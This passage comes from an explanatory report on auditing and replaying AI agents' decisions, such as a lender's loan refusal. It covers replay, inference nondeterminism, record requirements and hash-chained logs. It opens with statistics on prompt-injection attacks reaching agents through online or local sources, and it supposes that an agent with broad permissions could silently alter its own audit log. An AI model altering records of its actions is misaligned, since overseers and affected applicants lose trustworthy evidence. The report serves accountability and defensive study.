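| Share of attack runs that succeeded | 57.9% | 56.5% |

Most of the successful attacks came through online services only because most of the test cases used that channel. The attacks succeeded about equally often through both channels.

After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed to produce, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimated that the odds of success were 1.15 times as high through online services as through the other channel. The 95 per cent interval for this odds ratio ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are consistent with odds anywhere from about a third lower through online services to twice as high.

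The order reverses among the runs in which the researchers could locate the agent's first contact with the malicious text. In those runs, attacks succeeded 58.5 per cent of the time through online services and 65.8 per cent through local sources. But the researchers located that contact in 97 per cent of the online runs and only 69 per cent of the local ones, so this comparison is unreliable too. Even without an attack, tasks failed more often when they involved online services (13.5 against 8.8 per cent).

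A lender could make the same mistake by reading only its refusals. If 85 per cent of them mentioned high debts, the lender would still need to know what share of approved applicants also had them.

### The missing experiment

To settle how well readers find causes, researchers would need to test readers' attributions by intervening on ordinary runs of a deployed agent. A reader would first name the step in the transcript that they think caused the failure. The researchers would then change that step and, separately, several others, continue the run many times from each change, and check whether changing the named step had the largest effect. The failures would have to occur naturally, because injected errors can be conspicuous.

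The test should also include decisions that nobody has shown to be wrong. All the benchmarks above start from a failure, so a judge knows there is a mistake to find. A decision to refuse a loan may contain no mistake, and every step might look correct even if the applicant's address caused the refusal.

Canale and Soulis replayed corrections in a simulated online shop and showed that a reader can often find a useful place to intervene, though not necessarily the step that caused the failure. Some other methods define the cause by an intervention but never carry one out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp quote one such method, AgentLocate, as approximating the intervention "by reasoning over the logged trajectory".

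Mahale has published a plan for comparing monitoring tools with interventions, but it had not been run as of September 2026. The plan would rank the steps of each decision twice, once by what a tool would highlight and once by their measured effect on the outcome. Mahale predicts that the two rankings will agree poorly, with a correlation below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order). The main test is whether the tools rank recent or wordy steps higher even after accounting for each step's effect. Another test measures how often the tools rank the step with the dominant effect as negligible.

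The plan uses three signals from monitoring tools: how long a step took, how many tokens it produced, and whether it was the final action. None of them involves reading the step's text. The results would show whether an engineer can trust a monitoring dashboard, but testing whether a reader does better would require adding a judge that reads the transcript.

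## Can a past run be reconstructed and replayed?

An intervention needs a run that someone can restart. Restarting is fairly easy while engineers are still working on a case, but much harder six weeks later, when the applicant complains and the model, the credit file and the policy may all have changed.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish two standards for a restarted run. In an exact replay, the run repeats token for token until the investigator changes something. In a statistical replay, individual runs may differ, but the agent has the same chance of each outcome as it had originally. A statistical replay is enough to find out how often the lending agent would decline this applicant at another address. The lender needs an exact replay to find out whether the address made the difference in the original run, because chance also played a part in that run.

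### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A fixed seed and a temperature of zero look as if they should make a model repeatable. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable next token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that setting the temperature to zero is not enough to make a replay match the original run. The company's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged partway through a sentence about where Feynman was born: 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

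The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic can change the last digits of a model's scores, although no text passes between customers. This usually has no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. A seed does not prevent this because it controls the random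 draws, not the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

Thinking Machines Lab argued that a model gives the same result every time it processes the same batch. It rejected the more common explanation that results vary because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found an exception on one type of Nvidia chip, where four runs of the same prompt, processed alone, produced two different texts until they switched off one software component.

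These differences can also change an agent's actions. When Qi and colleagues changed only the shape of the batch, the model made a different tool call on two of 188 queries. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but if a lender makes thousands of decisions, some would probably depend on server load. Long written reasoning adds to the risk. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can lead a reasoning model into a different chain of thought.

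Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by making each operation add its numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. With this fix, a test with 1,000 requests on one chip took 42 seconds instead of 26. *CoRun* (2026) measured a larger slowdown, with servers losing up to 74 per cent of their throughput.

Newer methods guarantee reproducible output only for the requests that need it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes one called LLM-42, which checks the fast result and redoes the work if the check fails, so the amount of extra work depends on how much of the traffic needs the guarantee. Qi and colleagues instead fix the shape of the batch, and one version of their method increased response time by less than 1 per cent compared with ordinary batching.

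Exact replay of a model is possible, but only if the server is set up for it before the run. If the provider used an ordinary server, the lender's log does not show what else was in the batch, and no later fix can recover that information. Exact replay also requires the same chips and software versions, so a provider that has upgraded its servers may be unable to reproduce its own answer. An investigator can still recompute the activations from the recorded tokens.

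Pakhomov and Nijkamp reproduced all 34 calls exactly on a system they ran themselves. But when they sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, none of the four outputs they could compare matched. The temperature was 1.0, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed.

### Restoring everything else

A faithful replay needs the documents the agent originally read as well as the same model. Since the refusal, the credit agency may have corrected the file and the lender may have revised section 4.2. If the replayed agent fetches today's versions, the lender will learn how the agent treats a different case.

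Engineers often save a system's state at one moment as a snapshot. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a restored snapshot behaves like the original. They used 24 states of a simulated environment in which tool calls failed at random, either 5 or 20 per cent of the time. They replaced the language model with a fixed script so that the model could not cause any differences. They also computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for each restored copy and confirmed that it matched the saved state's.

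| Comparison | States that differed, with 5% tool failures | States that differed, with 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run, after saving the random stream's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The restored copies often had different tool failures from the live run because each copy restarted the random stream, the fixed sequence of numbers that a generator produces from its seed. The live run had already used some of these numbers before the snapshot. The copies all had the same failures as one another, so an engineer who compared only the copies would have concluded that the snapshots worked. Repeating all the recorded steps did rebuild the state correctly, because it used up the same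 random numbers.

The task ended with the same result in every comparison because the script retried each failed call until it succeeded. A lender that checked only whether its replay ended in a refusal could miss this kind of mismatch. The test does not show how much the mismatch would matter with a real model, which might respond to a failed credit search by deciding without the search results.

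In a second environment, restoring the database had no effect at first because the software kept using a copy in its memory. It reported no error, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp noticed the problem only because they had compared the restored state with the saved one.

### Tools that act on the world

A replay should not repeat every step of the original run. If a replay of the loan case calls the real tool for recording decisions, the applicant will have a second refusal on file and may get a second letter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) separates work that software can safely repeat, such as searching files, from actions that change what other people see, such as creating a support ticket.

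Engineers prevent accidental repeats with an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when software retries an action. If the receiving system has already processed that key, it returns the earlier result instead of acting again. The key does not make it safe to replay a case with a change, because if the changed run ends in an approval, that approval is a new action that the real system could carry out.

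The replay therefore has to use simulated tools that return the recorded results. This works as long as the agent makes the same requests as in the original run. If the address in the credit file is changed, the agent might ask for a section of the policy it never opened originally. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, recommends deciding in advance how the simulated tools will handle such requests. A full copy of the lender's databases from that morning could answer more of them than a list of recorded replies, but would cost more to keep.

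According to Jarmak, a replay should reuse recorded results that do not depend on the changed step and discard those that do. It should also store the new steps in a separate branch from the originals, so that no one reading the log later mistakes a test approval for a real one.

A crash can also leave investigators unsure what happened in the original run. In one of Jarmak's examples, an agent requests a support ticket and the ticket system creates it, but the agent's software fails before saving the reply. The log shows a request with no result, and investigators can confirm that the ticket exists only by checking the ticket system's own records.

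### The same decision by a different route

Anyone replaying a run also has to decide what counts as a match. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs of agents on two synthetic financial tasks: investigating transaction alerts and handling data errors. The agents ran each case either three or eight times. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled data errors, all three runs reached the same decision in 84 per cent of cases, but they used the same tools in the same order in only 26 per cent.

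In one case, a trade had a negative price. All three runs ended with a decision to quarantine the record, but only the first also called a tool to escalate the problem to a person. Conversely, in three of the transaction cases, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used the same sequence of tools in all eight runs but did not always reach the same decision.

How often repeated runs all agree depends on the number of runs. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of one decision and a 10 per cent chance of another, three runs will all agree 73 per cent of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43 per cent of the time. A lender that replays a case once and gets the same answer has learned little about how stable the decision is.

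A matching decision is also weak evidence that the replay took the same steps as the original run. The lending agent might refuse the applicant again without opening the policy, in which case an explanation that cited section 4.2 would not be true of the replay.

### What existing records contain

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, lists six things that a record must contain before anyone can replay a decision under changed conditions:

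- the exact version of the model;
- the full input, including tool descriptions and any relevant memory;
- the seed or sampling settings, or a statement of how much the output may vary;
- what any monitoring system saw;
- the permissions and policy in force;
- enough information to recreate the tools and their surroundings.

The version of Solozobov's software archived in July 2026 scores records on twelve related fields. Each field earns 1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, and the record's score is the average. Four records scored between 0.458 and 0.833, but none met the replay conditions that the software checks. The highest-scoring record was an artificial one that Solozobov had built as a well-documented example. The three real records did not fully identify the model version.

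Four records provide little information about companies' private logs, and two of them were public traces that nobody had prepared as evidence. The software checks only part of the list, and only whether information is present. Solozobov did not run any replays. The snapshots in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test also looked complete, but a comparison with the live run showed that they were not.

### Twelve requirements for a replayable record

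Mahale sets out twelve requirements, in three cumulative levels, for the records an organisation would need to keep so that someone could trace a decision to a particular step. An orderable record lets a reader reconstruct the sequence of steps. A replayable record also lets an investigator change one step and rerun the rest with the same randomness as the original run. A contestable record adds what an outsider needs to challenge the result.

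| Level | What the organisation must record or do | Cost | Does the loan log meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderable | 1. Identify the run, number its steps and say which earlier output each step used | Careful record-keeping | Partly: it has times but no links |
| Orderable | 2. Label each step, for example as a model call or a retrieval | Careful record-keeping | Mostly |
| Orderable | 3. Keep every input and output, or a hash of it with the content stored elsewhere | Storage that grows with use | Partly: it has only a summary of the reasoning |
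| Orderable | 4. Define the outcome by a fixed rule that uses no model | Careful record-keeping | No, but "declined counts as 1" would do |
| Replayable | 5. Tie each random draw to a key for the run and the step | Free at the design stage, impossible to add later | No |
| Replayable | 6. Keep the probabilities from which the model chose | The most expensive | No |
| Replayable | 7. Record the exact model, software and chip | Careful record-keeping | Partly: it has the model version |
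| Replayable | 8. Declare whether each tool is safe to repeat | Careful record-keeping | No |
| Replayable | 9. Keep outside data as the tool read it, with the time | Storage that grows with use | Yes, if the lender kept the full documents |
| Contestable | 10. Keep the run's record as long as the system's documentation | A change of policy | It depends on the lender's retention rules |
| Contestable | 11. Make one party accountable for the whole record, or give everyone's parts a shared identifier | Agreement between organisations | Partly: it has the provider's response identifier |
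| Contestable | 12. Report the direction of each measured effect and how many ratios of effects were undefined | Careful record-keeping | No, because nobody has measured any effects |

Under the fifth requirement, a replay gets the same random number at a given step however many draws it has already made. This would also have prevented the mismatch in the snapshot test, because the copies' random numbers would not have depended on their position in a sequence.

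The sixth requirement could need a lot of storage. A model may choose each token from about 100,000 possibilities. At two bytes each, the probabilities for one choice take up about 200 kilobytes, so a refusal with 1,000 tokens of reasoning would need about 200 megabytes. Mahale would accept a suitable summary instead, and says that estimates are still possible without this requirement, but less precise.

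The loss of precision could be large. In one of Mahale's calculations with 100,000 possible tokens, reusing the random number kept the original token only 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the method that uses both sets of probabilities. But anyone who still has the weights could recompute the original probabilities from the recorded tokens, apart from rounding differences, so storing the probabilities matters most if the model may no longer be available.

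The steps in the loan log can almost be put in order. If the log recorded links between them, the lender could establish what the agent read before refusing the loan and check whether section 4.2 supports the refusal. Only the provider could supply the full reasoning.

With a replayable record, the lender could test whether the same run, with the same random draws, would have ended in an approval if the address had been different. The lender cannot create such a record alone, because the provider controls the random draws and the chips.

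Mahale regards the replayable level as the point at which we can tell which component caused a decision. That is right for assigning responsibility to one step of one run. But a statistical replay is enough to test whether the address influences the agent, and it needs only the full documents and the same model version.

With a contestable record, the applicant's own expert could check the lender's test, because the record would still exist and the response identifier would connect the lender's part to the provider's. No organisation has yet tried to meet the specification, and Mahale's cost estimates are based on reasoning rather than measurement.

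### Who can change the log

The lender's log has been accurate so far, but because the lender stores it, an administrator could change the debt figure or delete a failed credit search before the applicant's expert arrives. An agent with broad permissions might be able to do the same. Solozobov quotes Nian and colleagues' observation that agents' records are "seldom protected against silent modification".

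A hash chain makes later changes detectable. The hash function, H, gives a completely different fingerprint if even one character of the text changes. The software computes the hash of each log entry from the entry's text and the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

If someone changes the debt payments in the 10:04:02 entry from £1,100 to £900, that entry no longer matches its hash. Correcting the hash breaks the match for the 10:04:03 entry, and so on to the end of the log.

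Someone with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain. The lender can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside body. Any change to earlier entries would then produce a hash that doesn't match the outside body's copy. That copy also exposes the removal of entries from the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. The outside body learns nothing about the applicant, because it receives only the hash.

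A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly that text. If the lender holds the key, though, it can change the log and sign it again. A signature from the provider on each model response would be stronger, because the lender could not alter the response without invalidating the signature.

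Neither method shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Khatchadourian's study gives two examples of errors that a hash chain would have preserved. For calls to Anthropic's models, the logs gave the temperature as zero, although the software had never sent that setting. When the software could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it logged a default decision without marking it as a default.

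The software also rewrote the logs of cases in which the decision changed between runs, leaving their lists of tool outputs empty. A hash chain would have revealed the rewriting only if it had started beforehand, because a later one would have protected the incomplete version.

Hashes also do not reveal that information was never recorded. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshot test, hashes detected all 45 deliberate changes to recorded fields, but could not show that the random stream's position was missing, because no field held it. Similarly, if the lender's software never logs failed credit searches, the chain will still be intact.

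Exact replay could check some log entries. If the provider had run the model in a repeatable mode, an auditor could submit the recorded input to the same system and see whether it returned the recorded output. This would expose an invented model response, but to detect an invented credit file, the auditor would have to compare the file with the credit agency's copy.

### Keeping enough without keeping everything

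A complete trace of the loan decision contains the applicant's income, debts and home address. Jarmak, citing Chan and colleagues, warns that stable identifiers can reveal sensitive relationships between users, agents and actions, and that a central store of traces gives its owner considerable power to observe people. The identifiers that let an investigator follow one run also make it easier to assemble a person's history.

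Providers reduce this risk by deleting their copies early. The applicant then has no second copy to compare with the lender's log, and has to rely on whatever protection the lender gave the log at the time.

Mahale would keep the record of each run for as long as the system's documentation is kept, which is ten years under the AI Act. European data protection law, however, limits how long organisations may keep personal data. Mahale raises this conflict but does not analyse it.

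The lender could put only hashes in the chain and store the documents separately, so that it could delete a credit file without breaking the chain. Someone could still work out a monthly income from its hash by trying every plausible figure until one matched. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and delete that number along with the document. After the deletion, the chain would still show that nobody had changed the order of the entries, but nobody could use it to replay the decision.

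The lender could also keep full records only for refusals, since those are the decisions people usually dispute. Those records would be enough to correct a debt figure, but investigating discrimination also requires the records of approvals.
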